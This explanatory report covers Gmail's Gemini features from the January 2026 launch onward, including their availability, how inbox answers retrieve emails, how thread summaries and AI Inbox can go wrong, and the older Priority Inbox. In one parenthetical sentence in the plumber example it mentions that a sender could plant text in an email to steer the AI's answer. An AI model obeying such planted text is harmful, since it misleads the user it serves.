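# Gemini 3 in Gmail: the January 2026 launch, how the features work, and the dispute over them

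## What Google announced and who can use it

Gmail, Google's email service, opened in 2004 and has three billion users by Google's count. On January 8, 2026, Google announced new Gemini features for Gmail in a blog post, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, and began adding them. Gemini is Google's family of large language models, and also the name of the assistant built on them. The features read a person's mail to summarize long conversations, answer questions about what the inbox contains, draft and correct outgoing messages, and list things to do in a separate view. Google described the aim as a "personal, proactive inbox assistant".

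Blake Barnes, who heads product for Gmail, had briefed reporters the day before. He told them that 85% of the users Google had surveyed thought AI in Gmail was most helpful when it used their own content to tailor its responses, according to *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026). The figure doesn't measure how many of them wanted AI in Gmail at all.

### Language models, Gemini 3 and the older AI in Gmail

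A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to a request. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal settings (usually billions of numbers) to make later predictions more accurate. Developers then train it further on examples of requests and good responses. Gmail gives the program a request along with the user's email, and the program writes a reply one fragment at a time. Because the reply is new text and not a copied passage, it can be shorter and plainer than the emails it is based on, but it can also be wrong about their contents.

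Gemini 3 was Google's newest generation of models at the time of the announcement. Google had released it in November 2025, less than two months earlier.

Gmail had used other kinds of AI for years, including its spam filter and Smart Reply, which offers short ready-made answers under a message. *How to use Gemini in Gmail to manage your inbox* (Fernandez Guajardo, 2024) also lists nudging, which brings messages that may still need an answer back to the user's attention. In 2024 Google made Gemini generally available in a side panel next to the mail, where users could ask for a summary, a draft or a suggested response. Summaries at first came only on request. On a phone, the user tapped a "Summarize this email" button and Gemini opened with the result. *New Gemini summary cards now available in the Gmail app* (Google, 2025), dated May 29, announced cards that replaced this step by showing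 the summary in the message view.

Much of the January launch changed the price and availability of existing features. Paying customers already had summaries, and Munis notes that Help Me Write, the drafting tool, had also been a paid service. The task list and the ability to ask questions about the inbox were new to most users.

### The features at launch

Google uses the name "AI Overview" for two functions. A thread summary is a short account of an email conversation that appears above its messages. An inbox answer is a response generated by Gmail that appears above the search results when someone types a question in ordinary language. This report names them separately because Google offered thread summaries for free but charged for inbox answers.

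| Feature | What it does | Who could use it on January 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thread summary | Condenses a long email conversation into key points | All personal accounts, free |
| Help Me Write | Drafts an email from a short instruction, or polishes an existing text | All personal accounts, free |
| Suggested Replies | Offers one-click responses that imitate the user's way of writing; the successor to Smart Reply | All personal accounts, free |
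| Inbox answer | Answers a question from the contents of the user's mail | Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers |
| Proofread | Checks grammar, tone and style | Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers |
| AI Inbox | Lists suggested to-dos and topics to catch up on | "Trusted testers", people whom Google lets use a feature before its wider release |

All of the features launched first in the United States and in English. Google's post says the free features are for "everyone" and mentions the restriction only in its last paragraph, so readers in other countries could easily have thought the news applied to them. MacRumors' *Gmail Users Can Now Use These Three AI Features Without Paying* (2026) said more plainly that the rollout covered personal accounts in the US that day and would reach other countries later.

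What a person can use depends on the kind of account. A personal Gmail account costs nothing, and its owner can add one of Google's consumer AI subscriptions. Google AI Plus is the cheapest, Pro comes next and Ultra is the dearest. Google introduced Pro and Ultra in May 2025 at US prices of $19.99 and $249.99 a month. Organisations buy Google Workspace instead, the set of office apps that includes Gmail, Docs, Drive and Calendar. Workspace comes in editions with names such as Business Starter, Business Plus and Enterprise Standard. (Business Plus has nothing to do with Google AI Plus, though the names invite the confusion.)

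### How access widened during 2026

The January launch did not include Workspace customers, who got the features in stages, starting with Proofread. Its rollout to the Business and Enterprise editions began on February 4, according to a copy of Google's notice on the website Devicebase. Google said customers would get higher usage limits as a promotion, and that per-user limits might follow.

On February 19 Google opened two more functions to business customers in Gemini Alpha, a programme for testing features before general release. These were inbox answers and a personalised form of Help Me Write, which draws on past emails, chats and files in Google Drive (Barnes, *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers*, 2026). General release of inbox answers to eligible business and education plans began on April 22 (Google, *Search faster and smarter with AI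 Overviews in Gmail search*, 2026). The personalised Help Me Write followed on May 5 for Workspace editions and for Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers, although in January Google had promised it for "next month".

Android Authority's *Google opens its smartest Gmail writing feature to basically everyone* (2026) is typical of how the press reported these steps. "Everyone" here includes only people with a Workspace or premium account. Free users have a basic version of the tool, which does not look anything up in their mail or files.

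AI Inbox reached cheaper plans faster. On March 31 Google released a trial version to Ultra subscribers in the US, who paid $249.99 a month. In *Gmail's new AI Inbox is finally here*, Android Authority doubted that the feature alone could justify the fee. Ultra also includes 30 terabytes of storage, YouTube Premium and the highest usage limits on Google's other AI tools, so few people would have bought it just for email. On May 19 Google announced at I/O, its yearly developer conference, that Pro and Plus subscribers would get AI Inbox too. Android Authority reported that the same update brought better access to files and support for personalised responses.

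Organisations had to wait for AI Inbox until October. Google's notices to Workspace administrators, reproduced in Releasebot's *Gmail Updates & Release Notes* (2026), give starting dates of October 12 for organisations that have chosen to receive new functions early and October 26 for the rest. The notice contradicts itself on who qualifies. Its list of eligible editions includes Business Starter, Enterprise Starter and an education plan, but a note at the end puts the Starter and Education editions off to "the coming months". Google's plan-by-plan help page supports the note, listing AI Inbox for the Standard and Plus editions and Frontline Plus, but not for Starter.

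Gmail Live, a voice search of the inbox, was not part of the January announcement. A user speaks a question into the phone and hears an answer. Google's *Use your voice to get more done in Gmail, Docs, and Keep* includes the example of asking for a flight's gate number. Droid Life (2026) found a beta available to Pro and Ultra subscribers at the end of June, and Google opened the feature to Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers in early September, according to TechRadar's *You can now talk to Gemini directly in your Google Docs*. Workspace customers began getting it on October 15. Mehta (2026), in *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails*, reports that it does not yet work on Android tablets and that personal accounts still need a paid plan for both Gmail Live and AI Inbox.

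The free features spread outside the US with less publicity. In June, an Android Authority writer in India noticed thread summaries in his free account, though only on a few conversations. The site's article *Gmail's AI summaries are live for everyone* (2026) then reported that Google had updated a support page to list the summaries as available worldwide to free, paid and Workspace accounts. The summaries worked in English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish.

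Google began rolling out inbox answers beyond the US on September 3 and announced the expansion on September 15. The feature was available to people on paid plans who had set Gmail to English. The eligible consumer plans now included Plus, which had not been listed in April. Releasebot reproduces an exclusion for personal accounts in the European Economic Area (the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan. TuttoAndroid's *Le panoramiche IA nella ricerca di Gmail sono disponibili per tutti* (2026) reported the same exclusion to Italian readers.

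In the latest expansion, on November 10, Google (2026) announced that thread summaries and the plain form of Help Me Write would go to all Workspace users aged 18 and over. Previously, only certain editions had included them. Google said it expects educators and students to be among those who benefit. Both features are on by default, and an administrator or the user can turn them off. Google said the features could take up to 15 days to appear, which puts the end of the rollout in late November.

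### Who can use what in December 2026

The table sets out where these steps had led by the start of December.

| Feature | Free personal account | Personal account with a Google AI plan | Workspace | Countries and languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thread summary | Yes | Plus, Pro, Ultra | All customers | Worldwide; eight languages as of June |
| Help Me Write, plain | Yes in the US; Google's pages conflict on other countries | Plus, Pro, Ultra | All customers | Eight languages as of spring |
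| Help Me Write, personalised | No | Plus, Pro, Ultra | Business and Enterprise editions, some education plans | No country limit in the May notice |
| Suggested Replies | US only | Plus, Pro, Ultra | Business, Enterprise, Frontline Plus | English as of spring |
| Proofread | No | Plus, Pro, Ultra | Business, Enterprise, Frontline Plus | English as of spring |
| Inbox answer | No | Plus, Pro, Ultra, except in the EEA, UK, Switzerland and Japan | Business, Enterprise, Frontline Plus, some education plans | Worldwide apart from that exception; English |
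| AI Inbox | No | Plus, Pro, Ultra | Business and Enterprise Standard and Plus, Frontline Plus | US, English |
| Gmail Live | No | Plus, Pro, Ultra | Business, Enterprise, Frontline Plus, nonprofits | US, English; phones only |

Google requires users of Gmail's Gemini features to be 18 or over, whatever they pay, though younger teenagers can have Gmail accounts. The November expansion kept the age rule for school accounts.

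The exclusion of Europe and Japan from inbox answers covers only personal accounts. An employee in Munich whose company pays for Workspace can ask questions about her work inbox in English, but she cannot do the same with her personal inbox, even if she subscribes to Google AI Pro. Google gives no reason in its notice. In *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, it says in general terms that it will expand "consistent with local regulations". The excluded regions are also the ones where Google leaves its smart features, the settings that allow Gmail to process mail for such purposes, off by default. Privacy law is therefore the likely explanation, but Google has not tied it to this exclusion.

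Access is hardest to determine for free accounts outside the US, because Google's pages are inconsistent. Google's plan-by-plan help page lists Help Me Write, thread summaries and Suggested Replies as free for personal accounts "in the US". The November 10 post lists "users with personal Google accounts" among those who have summaries and Help Me Write, without specifying a country. Ogouchi (2026) interpreted this as covering every adult Gmail user and reported it to French readers in *Gmail : ces deux fonctions IA arrivent chez tous les utilisateurs majeurs*.

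Neither page is conclusive. The help page is out of date in at least one place. It includes AI Inbox for Workspace editions, which began only in October, but still lists inbox answers for Pro and Ultra subscribers and not for Plus subscribers, whom Google added in September. Its phrase "in the US" may also be out of date. The wording of the November post is weak evidence too, because it looks like a stock line. Google used almost the same sentence about Workspace customers and personal accounts in July, for a warning about replying to all, and on November 19, for a change to calendar emails. In the post, Google also treats personal account holders as already having the tools, and Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing tools to more Gmail users*, likewise reads the announcement as news for workplaces and schools.

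Free users outside the US very probably have thread summaries, at least in the eight languages, because a user in India saw them in a free account and Google's support page changed to match. Help Me Write is less certain. Google more likely than not now offers it free outside the US, because the November post includes it and is the newer and more specific document, but no comparable user report confirms this. Google has announced no free release of Suggested Replies outside the US.

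Anyone who has turned off smart features also can't use these tools. To get inbox answers, users must have two smart feature settings turned on, one for Gmail, Chat and Meet and another for Workspace as a whole.

### Which Gemini runs the features now

Google has been vague from the beginning about which features use Gemini 3. In its January post, it credited the model with "many of these improvements" without saying which ones. The word "many" implies that some ran on something else.

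Later notices are even vaguer about the model. Those for inbox answers in April and September, personalised drafting in May and the Workspace expansion in November do not name a version of Gemini. The October notice for Gmail Live refers only to "our latest Gemini models". Google does name models elsewhere. The same help page that lists the Gmail features says that the video tool in Google Vids uses Veo 3.

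By mid-September, TuttoAndroid was reporting on Gemini 3.8 Live, a newer Google model for spoken conversation. Google does not say in its notices whether Gmail Live uses it, or which model now writes Gmail's summaries and drafts. The name "Gemini 3 in Gmail" is therefore accurate for the January launch but may not describe the product in December. This matters for judging quality because reviewers in January and November may have tested different models under the same feature name, and nothing in Google's notices shows when the change took place.

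## How Gmail answers questions about an inbox and summarises threads

To answer a question about an inbox, Gmail first has to find the relevant emails, perhaps among tens of thousands. A thread summary doesn't need this search because the user has already opened the conversation. An inbox answer can therefore go wrong if Gmail selects the wrong emails, whichever Gemini model now writes the text.

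### Where keyword search falls short

In its launch post, Google gave the example of someone asking for the plumber who had quoted for a bathroom renovation the year before. A keyword search looks for messages containing the words typed. Suppose the plumber's email came from Dan Hartley with the subject "Estimate for the new shower room". It might not contain "plumber", "quote", "bathroom" or "renovation", in which case a search for "plumber quote" would miss it and could instead return a friend's complaint about her own plumber. Adding "last year" makes the search even less likely to find it, because emails carry dates but rarely contain that phrase.

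Experienced users try other words or use search operators, commands such as "from:", which restricts a search to one sender. Searching for Dan's name would find his email at once, but the user is asking for that name. Google complains in the post that people had to become a "power searcher", and that even a successful search left them with a list of messages to read.

Gmail has kept keyword search, which is still better for finding an exact string such as an invoice number. The usual results load while Gmail prepares its AI answer, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces the future of Gmail with AI Inbox* (2026). Gmail doesn't show an AI answer if the search contains an operator.

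### Finding the emails, then writing the answer

Google's help page *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search* briefly explains that Gmail "first finds the most relevant emails" and then generates an answer from the information in them. Although Google doesn't use the term on the page, these two steps match retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a system searches for relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them.

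The search is necessary because a language model has no information about Dan Hartley. *EnronQA* (2025) is a set of test questions about the emails of the failed energy company Enron. Researchers put the questions to a model with and without the relevant email, to separate those that required reading it from those a model could guess or had memorised. For most private mail, a model has almost no chance of having memorised the answer, so if Gmail doesn't supply the right email, the model can only guess or respond that it has no answer.

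Gmail also can't simply give the model the whole inbox, because a model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. *The life of a prompt* (Chilakapati and Camery, 2024) puts Gemini's limit at 2 million tokens (fragments of text), or about 3,000 pages. Someone who receives 20 emails a day has 73,000 after ten years, which would fill about 18,000 pages at a quarter of a page each. Context windows may have grown since 2024, but long inputs also take time to process. Google cites both window size and delay as reasons for not fetching all of a business customer's data.

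### Search by meaning

That explanation comes from *Workspace Intelligence*, Google's white paper for organisations about the system that finds material for Gemini in their mail, files, chats and calendars. Google announced the system on April 22, 2026 (Google, *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls*, 2026).

The white paper contrasts keyword matching with search by embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, that a trained program computes from a piece of text. Training arranges the numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes embeddings for stored material in advance. When a question arrives, it computes one for the question and looks for the closest matches. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

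similarity = (q · e) / (|q| × |e|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and e is the embedding of an email. A value near 1 means the two embeddings point in almost the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little to do with each other. Google doesn't say which measure it uses. Google's example is a search for "Q3 revenue projections" that finds a document titled "Fall Financial Estimates", though the two share no words. In the same way, Gmail could match a question about a bathroom quote to an estimate for a shower room.

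However, an email with a similar meaning can still be the wrong one. Two plumbers' quotes for the same bathroom will have very similar embeddings, and so will one plumber's first quote and his revised one. A system needs other information, such as dates and senders, to tell them apart.

Google says the system interprets the question, plans where to look, and then searches several sources. If it finds too little, it can search again. It then scores and compresses the results before passing them to Gemini. A simpler Google guide gives removing messy email chains and extra links as an example of this step. This saves space, but it could also remove needed information, such as a price that appears only in the quoted part of a chain.

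How much of this applies to Gmail depends on the type of account. Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features* states that users may lose inbox answers if an administrator switches off Gmail as a source, which is good evidence that the business version relies on the system. The evidence is weaker for personal accounts, because Google wrote these documents for organisations and individual subscribers had inbox answers more than three months before the announcement. Google probably uses much of the same technology for both, but the documents don't establish this.

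Google's help page and white paper both omit details that would help a user judge an answer, such as how many emails Gmail passes to the model, how heavily it weighs a recent date, and how often the search misses something relevant. The help page also doesn't cover attachments. How Gmail handles them could matter a good deal in the plumber example, since tradespeople often send a quote as a PDF attached to a one-line email.

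### The plumber question, step by step

Suppose someone asks Google's question in June 2026 and the inbox contains these three emails, invented for illustration.

| Date | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| March 3, 2025 | Dan Hartley | Estimate for the new shower room: $4,200 |
| March 20, 2025 | Marta Ruiz | Quote for your bathroom renovation: $5,100 |
| April 9, 2025 | Dan Hartley | Revised figure, now with tiling: $4,850 |

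A good answer would name both plumbers, because the user has forgotten that there were two, and would give Dan's later price.

Gmail first has to interpret the question. "Last year" should mean 2025. If Gmail takes it to mean the past twelve months, all three emails fall outside the period and the search may return nothing useful.

Gmail then searches the inbox. Unlike Dan's emails, Marta's uses the same words as the question, so it may rank far above his. If only hers reaches the model, Gmail will answer that the plumber was Marta Ruiz, who quoted $5,100. A real email supports that answer, but the user, who may have hired Dan, gets no sign that Dan's emails were left out.

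Even when the search finds Dan, it may find the March estimate and not the April revision, or it may find both and the model may pick the older figure. Nothing in the March email shows that Dan later changed his price, so the model has to compare the emails' dates to tell which figure is current. The same problem affects the example Barnes gave business customers, a question about the latest status of a contract, because an old status report can be clear and detailed but out of date.

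The last step is the writing. With all three emails in front of it, the model could attach Marta's price to Dan's name, which produces a false statement out of two true ones. It could also add something that no email contains, for instance that the price includes removing the old bath, because quotes for bathrooms often do. (A sender could also plant text in an email to steer the answer, which is a security problem and not an ordinary mistake.)

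Mistakes in the text Gmail writes are the easiest to catch, since the user can compare it with the email, but it is much harder to notice when Gmail has missed an email.

### How small errors multiply

A simple calculation shows why questions that need several emails are riskier. The rates in it are illustrative and are not measurements of Gmail. Assume that the search finds each needed email 90% of the time, and that the model reads whatever it receives correctly 95% of the time. Assume also that the errors are independent, so that one miss makes another no more likely. An answer that needs n emails is then right with probability

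0.90ⁿ × 0.95

For one email, this gives 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, or about 86%. For three it gives 0.729 × 0.95, or about 69%, and for five about 56%. These figures apply the 95% once, to reading the whole set. If the model had a separate 5% chance of misreading each email, the three-email figure would fall to about 63%.

At these rates, most failures come from the search. A model that never misread anything would raise the three-email figure only from 69% to 73%, while a search that found each email 99% of the time would raise it to 92%. A newer Gemini model that only writes better would therefore do little to make these answers more accurate.

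The weakest assumption is that the search finds each email independently. Three emails in one thread will often be found together or not at all. If they always were, an answer that needs all three would be right 86% of the time, the same as an answer that needs only one. Repetition also helps, because when either of two emails contains the answer, the search has a 99% chance of finding at least one. The calculation is most worrying for answers that depend on facts scattered across unrelated emails, with each fact appearing only once.

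Google encourages such questions. In April it gave the example of a user asking which of a supplier's invoices they have paid and which are still outstanding. To answer correctly, Gmail has to find every invoice and every payment. Repeating the search may not help much, because a system that has found six invoices has no obvious way to detect that it missed a seventh.

*The ReQAP System for Question Answering over Personal Information* (2025) tested questions like this on invented data: 20 fictional people with about 40,000 recorded events each, and 3,500 complex questions about them. ReQAP, which breaks a question into smaller operations on the records, did substantially better than ordinary retrieval-augmented generation with every language model tried. A version using a small model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) matched the version using GPT-4o on exact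 answers. Those models are old by December 2026 standards, and the scores can't be applied to Gmail. But the result suggests that for counting and combining records, how a system organises the work can matter more than the size of its model. Google's repeated searches may be a step towards organising the work this way, but it is unknown whether Gmail has anything like ReQAP's operations.

### Thread summaries

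Gmail doesn't have to search the inbox to summarise a thread, because the thread itself is the source. When Google introduced summary cards, it said they would appear automatically where helpful, such as on longer threads or messages with several replies, and would include new replies as they arrived. It gave no exact threshold. Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries* explains that users can still summarise other emails by pressing the "Summarize this email" button. If a user collapses a summary, it stays collapsed in that thread.

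If a thread mentions a task with a due date, Gmail can show a "Remind me" button beside the task in the summary. The reminder then appears at the top of the inbox on that date. A wrong date in the summary can therefore lead to a reminder on the wrong day, though the user can edit the date before relying on it.

Summaries can go wrong in different ways from searches. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) classifies errors in summaries of conversations. A summary may leave out a turn in the conversation, put turns in the wrong order, credit a statement to the wrong speaker or report something that nobody said. Another type, "view-point distortion", occurs when a summary presents a speaker's claim as established fact. For example, if a customer writes "I've paid the deposit" and the plumber replies that he can't see it, a summary that reads "Customer paid the deposit" states a disputed claim as fact.

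The categories come from dialogues, which differ from email. Each email has a sender and a time, which should make it easier to keep people apart. But replies often quote earlier messages in full, so one email can contain the words of three people, which could make it harder to tell who said what.

Omission is probably the most troublesome of these errors, since every summary leaves things out on purpose. A summary of a thirty-message thread about a renovation could be accurate and still omit the one sentence saying that the water will be off on Thursday. The model may rank that sentence as minor even though it matters most to the reader.

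Automatic tests can also miss such errors. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examined two common scores for summaries: ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings. Both scores fell more when a summary was harmlessly reworded than when it left out a speaker or credited the wrong one. The researchers instead tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone and compared the result with what the speaker had said. If the reconstruction fails, the summary has omitted or misattributed that speaker's contribution.

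Barnes told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types*, that Google relies heavily on "evals", sets of test cases that check whether AI output stays true to its source. The interview includes no scores and no explanation of how the tests treat a missing speaker or sentence. Gmail's real error rate has to come from measured accuracy and reviewers' tests.

### Links to the source emails

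Users can check a thread summary by scrolling down to the messages directly below it. An inbox answer draws on emails that the user hasn't opened, so Gmail adds links to them. Barnes told Lichtenberg that these links are how users can verify an answer.

The links let users catch some errors by opening the emails. In the plumber example, a click would show that the $5,100 came from Marta and not from Dan. The links don't help when the search misses an email, because the answer won't link to it. The ordinary results below the answer can partly make up for this if the user reads them.

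A link may also lead to a passage that doesn't support the statement. *Where did you get that?* (2025) tested automatic methods for linking statements in AI-written summaries to source sentences. Reviewers marked 12 statements as contradicted by a linked passage. In the tests on disaster reports, most of the contradictions arose because the passage described an earlier or later situation than the summary did. The same error could occur with Dan's two prices.

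The study's three reviewers disagreed with each other. One marked 11 contradictions, another marked four and the third marked none. Checking links was their task, and they probably took more care than someone looking for a plumber's name on a phone would. So the presence of links in Gmail is weak evidence that users will catch mistakes. Google also hasn't said whether Gemini chooses the links as it writes or another program matches them to the text afterwards, as in this study.

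### Gmail Live

Gmail Live puts the same kind of search into a spoken conversation, which the user starts by tapping an icon in the Gmail search bar. 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Gmail Live, Docs Live, and Keep Live* (2026) reports that the screen shows a transcript and links to the source emails. The user can ask a follow-up without repeating the context, or interrupt to change the subject. (The same article gives its availability as English worldwide, where the plan in May had been for the US only.)

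According to The Next Web (2026), Gmail Live, announced in May, works alongside keyword search rather than replacing it. The article links this design to Ask Photos, an AI search tool in Google Photos that had drawn widespread complaints about inaccuracy. In March 2026, Google added a switch that let Ask Photos users return to the classic search.

Speech adds new chances for error. The system may mishear a name, though a user who is looking at the screen can catch the mistake in the transcript. Follow-up questions can also carry an early mistake forward. If Gmail Live has wrongly identified Marta as the plumber, it will answer "What's her number?" with Marta's number. A user who is driving or walking will probably listen to the reply without opening any of the links.

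Kim (2026) announced Gmail Live in *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace*, and one of her examples was a question about what is happening at a child's school this week. Like the question about invoices, it may require several emails, including, for example, one that moves a concert from Thursday to Friday. The answer to the question about a flight's gate number can match the newest email and still be wrong, because airlines change gates and Gmail can only report the last one that reached the inbox.

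## How AI Inbox picks out tasks and topics

AI Inbox automatically goes through a user's recent mail, picks out what matters and lists the results in a separate view. It can remind users of a bill they had forgotten, whereas an inbox answer helps only those who know what to ask. The hard part is determining what matters, because two people can disagree about whether the same email is important.

### What the user sees

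On the web, AI Inbox appears in the side panel above the ordinary inbox, which is still available. 9to5Google's *Gmail rolling out AI Inbox beta for AI Ultra subscribers* describes a greeting with a count, and the time of the last refresh in the corner. In the phone app, AI Inbox has its own button between the inbox and Google Meet.

AI Inbox lists "Suggested to-dos" first. Each has a short summary in bold and a longer description of the task, such as paying a credit-card bill by a certain date. Below them, "Topics to catch up on" summarises updates, often from several threads, about subjects such as a coming trip or a recent purchase. The Verge, quoted in Briefly's *Google is taking over your Gmail inbox with AI*, said the to-dos in Google's January demonstration video were to reschedule a dentist appointment, reply to a coach and pay a sports tournament fee, and the topics included a team's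 soccer season.

Every item links to the email it came from. If a to-do draws on several threads, the view shows all of them, according to Android Authority's *I thought I’d hate Gmail’s new AI Inbox, but it’s surprisingly great* (2026).

According to Google's help page *Manage to-dos and topics with AI Inbox*, users can mark a to-do as done, remove it, rate it or report it as unsafe. They can also rate and report topics. A "Mark all as read" button clears the updates in the topics section and marks the underlying emails as read in the ordinary inbox. Someone who reads only the summaries and presses the button therefore loses the bold type that showed which emails they hadn't opened, and is less likely to find anything a summary left out.

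The first list can take up to seven days to appear after a user turns on smart features. The view may also be empty for people who haven't sent or received mail recently.

### Which mail Gmail considers

Jay Peters tried the tester version for The Verge in January and found that AI Inbox included two conversations he had already archived (removed from the inbox without deleting). Both were with his wife, about tax preparation and potty training their toddler.

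Google's help page, as of June 2026, rules this out. AI Inbox uses only messages in the Primary tab, not those in Social or Promotions, and it filters out spam and anything the user has archived, deleted, muted or snoozed. Android Authority's reviewer gave the same rules that month, but his wording is so close to Google's that his article adds little independent confirmation. The most likely explanation is that Google changed how AI Inbox treats archived mail after the tester stage. It seems to have changed the treatment of snoozed mail too, since Android Authority reported in January that the view would remind users of emails they had snoozed.

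Leaving out archived mail makes sense for people who archive a message once they have dealt with it, but it works badly for those who archive everything as soon as they have read it. An archived conversation about taxes can still need action, and Peters might have found the reminder useful.

AI Inbox doesn't support attachments, encrypted emails or delegated inboxes, which are accounts that someone manages for another person. The lack of attachment support probably matters most to ordinary users, because a bill's due date may appear only in an attached PDF.

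Because AI Inbox covers only the Primary tab, mistakes in Gmail's tab sorting also affect it. If Gmail has put a school's email about a permission slip under Promotions, Gemini can't list the slip as a to-do.

AI Inbox now draws on more sources than it did at first. Google initially said that it used only Gmail, including emails sent by other apps, so it could show a calendar invitation that arrived by email but couldn't look in the calendar itself. The help page now says that the link beside an item may open an email, a chat "or another source", and Mehta mentions updates that let AI Inbox draw on other Google apps such as Calendar.

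For newsletters and other bulk mail, these rules matter more than any judgement of importance. A shop's sale announcement will usually be in Promotions and so won't appear, while its order confirmation can appear as a topic. Dana McKay, who studies how people interact with technology at RMIT University in Australia, told Information Age that many people will come to use the AI layer by default and ignore whatever it doesn't show. She expects people to start writing in ways that suit AI, and marketers to race to adapt. An obvious tactic would be to aim for the Primary tab and phrase an offer as a task with a deadline. AI Inbox is still a separate view for paying users in one country, so it can't yet have had much effect on bulk senders.

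### How Gmail judges importance

Google's launch post lists three signals that identify the people who matter to a user: whom the user emails frequently, who is in the user's contacts, and what relationships Gmail can infer from the messages. Barnes told The Verge that Gmail also considers what a user responds to fastest.

Gmail can get most of these from records of who wrote to whom and when, but inferring a relationship requires the text of the message. Suppose an email begins "Practice moves to Tuesday, so please tell Mia" and ends "Coach Lena". Lena isn't in the user's contacts and the user has never written to her, but the text shows that she coaches someone in the family.

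Signals about people don't help much with bills, which tend to come from addresses that nobody writes to, so Gmail has to look at what the message is about. Android Authority reported in January that the view would emphasise bills due soon, medical appointments, deliveries and changes to events. Google hasn't published how it weighs these signals, for instance whether a routine note from a spouse ranks above an electricity bill.

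### Priority Inbox, the 2010 predecessor

Google has tried to rank Gmail messages by importance before, and that time it published the method. It announced Priority Inbox on August 30, 2010, in *Email overload?* (Aberdeen, 2010). The feature divided the inbox into three parts: important and unread messages, starred messages, and everything else. According to the announcement, its signals included the people a user emailed most and the messages the user opened and answered. These are close to the signals Google names for AI Inbox.

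*The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, by Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, explains that the system predicted whether the user would act on a message, for example by opening or answering it, within a set time after delivery, rather than trying to define importance. Google could train the system without asking anyone to label their mail, because each user's later behaviour showed whether the prediction had been right.

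The prediction used several hundred features of each message. Some described the sender, such as the share of that sender's mail the user normally read. Others described the content, such as a recent term in the subject line, or the thread, such as whether the user had started it. The system multiplied each feature by a weight, added up the results and turned the total into a probability:

s = Σ fᵢgᵢ + Σ fᵢwᵢ

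p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here f stands for the features, g for weights shared by all users, and w for weights specific to one user. The first sum models how people in general treat such a message, and the second corrects that for the individual user. The second sum could also include features that the general model lacked.

In an example with invented scores, the general model gives an email from a local choir −1, or a 27% chance of action, because most people ignore such emails. One user sings in the choir and usually replies, so her personal weights add 2, which raises the total to 1 and the probability to 73%. If she ignores the email, the prediction was too high by 0.73, and the system lowers her weights for that kind of message. If she replies, the prediction was too low by only 0.27, and the system raises those weights by less. A correction she made by hand would count for more than either.

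The system also needed a threshold score above which it would mark a message as important. Google found that it couldn't work out the right threshold from behaviour alone, because many people opened mail that was interesting but not important, and users varied greatly in how much mail they wanted marked. The system gave each user a separate threshold and adjusted it whenever the user kept correcting its markings in the same direction.

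By its own measure, Priority Inbox was right about 80% of the time, give or take five points. Google also tested it on 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, and personalization helped a great deal. The general model alone got 45% of them wrong. Adding personal weights reduced this to 38%, and adding personal thresholds reduced it to 31%. These error rates are high because users mostly marked messages that the system had already misjudged, so they don't measure how often it failed on ordinary mail.

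Google employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues who received similar amounts but didn't use it. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) reported a 15% difference among Gmail users in general. People who chose the feature may already have been more disciplined about email, so neither figure shows how much time the feature itself saved.

### What changes when a language model reads the mail

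Android Authority's reviewer lives in an apartment complex whose online forum sends him dozens of emails a month. One arrived with the subject "A new post has been added to the wall," which he says he could easily have ignored. AI Inbox showed him that it contained a warning about unauthorised parking.

Priority Inbox would probably have ranked this email low. It could pick up individual terms in the text, but much of its evidence came from how the user had treated similar mail, and he had good reason to skip most of these messages. A language model can work out what this email is about, even if every earlier one from the same address was trivial.

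AI Inbox can also state the task. Priority Inbox scored messages, and a wrong score put a message in the wrong part of the inbox, but the user still read the sender's own words. AI Inbox writes a new sentence, which may give the wrong action, deadline or person. Suppose a parent organising a camping trip writes to two others: "Sam, could you bring the tent? Priya, please pay the $40 by Thursday." Gmail could choose the right email for Priya's list and still list bringing the tent as her task. It could also keep listing the $40 after she has paid in cash, because no email records the payment.

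Another difference is that Google hasn't defined what AI Inbox is trying to predict. Google can check a few days later whether a user acted on a message. Whether the message "needs your attention", as the help page puts it, is closer to what people want to know, but Google can't tell this from behaviour alone, because someone may ignore a bill that badly needed attention. Google may still use a statistical model to narrow down the mail before Gemini reads it, which would save computing time, but its public descriptions don't cover this.

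When the reviewer and his partner received the same email, AI Inbox sometimes highlighted it for only one of them. Personal signals could also explain this, because a system that ranks mail separately for each person will sometimes do this by design. It could equally be an error, and a user can't tell which.

### False alarms and missed tasks

A to-do list can include items that need no action or leave out items that do. The first error lowers precision, which is the share of listed items that need action, and the second lowers recall, which is the share of items needing action that appear on the list.

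Suppose 100 emails arrive in a week and 8 of them need action. AI Inbox lists 10 emails as to-dos, and 7 of those are right. (The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a test of Gmail.)

| | Needs action | Needs no action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Not listed | 1 | 89 | 90 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

Precision is 7 out of 10, or 70%, and recall is 7 out of 8, or 87.5%. Gmail sorted 96 of the 100 emails correctly, but overall accuracy would be a poor guide here because an empty list would have scored 92%.

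Some of the four mistakes are more serious than others. Dismissing the three false alarms takes the user half a minute if each takes ten seconds, but missing an email with an electricity bill could lead to a late fee.

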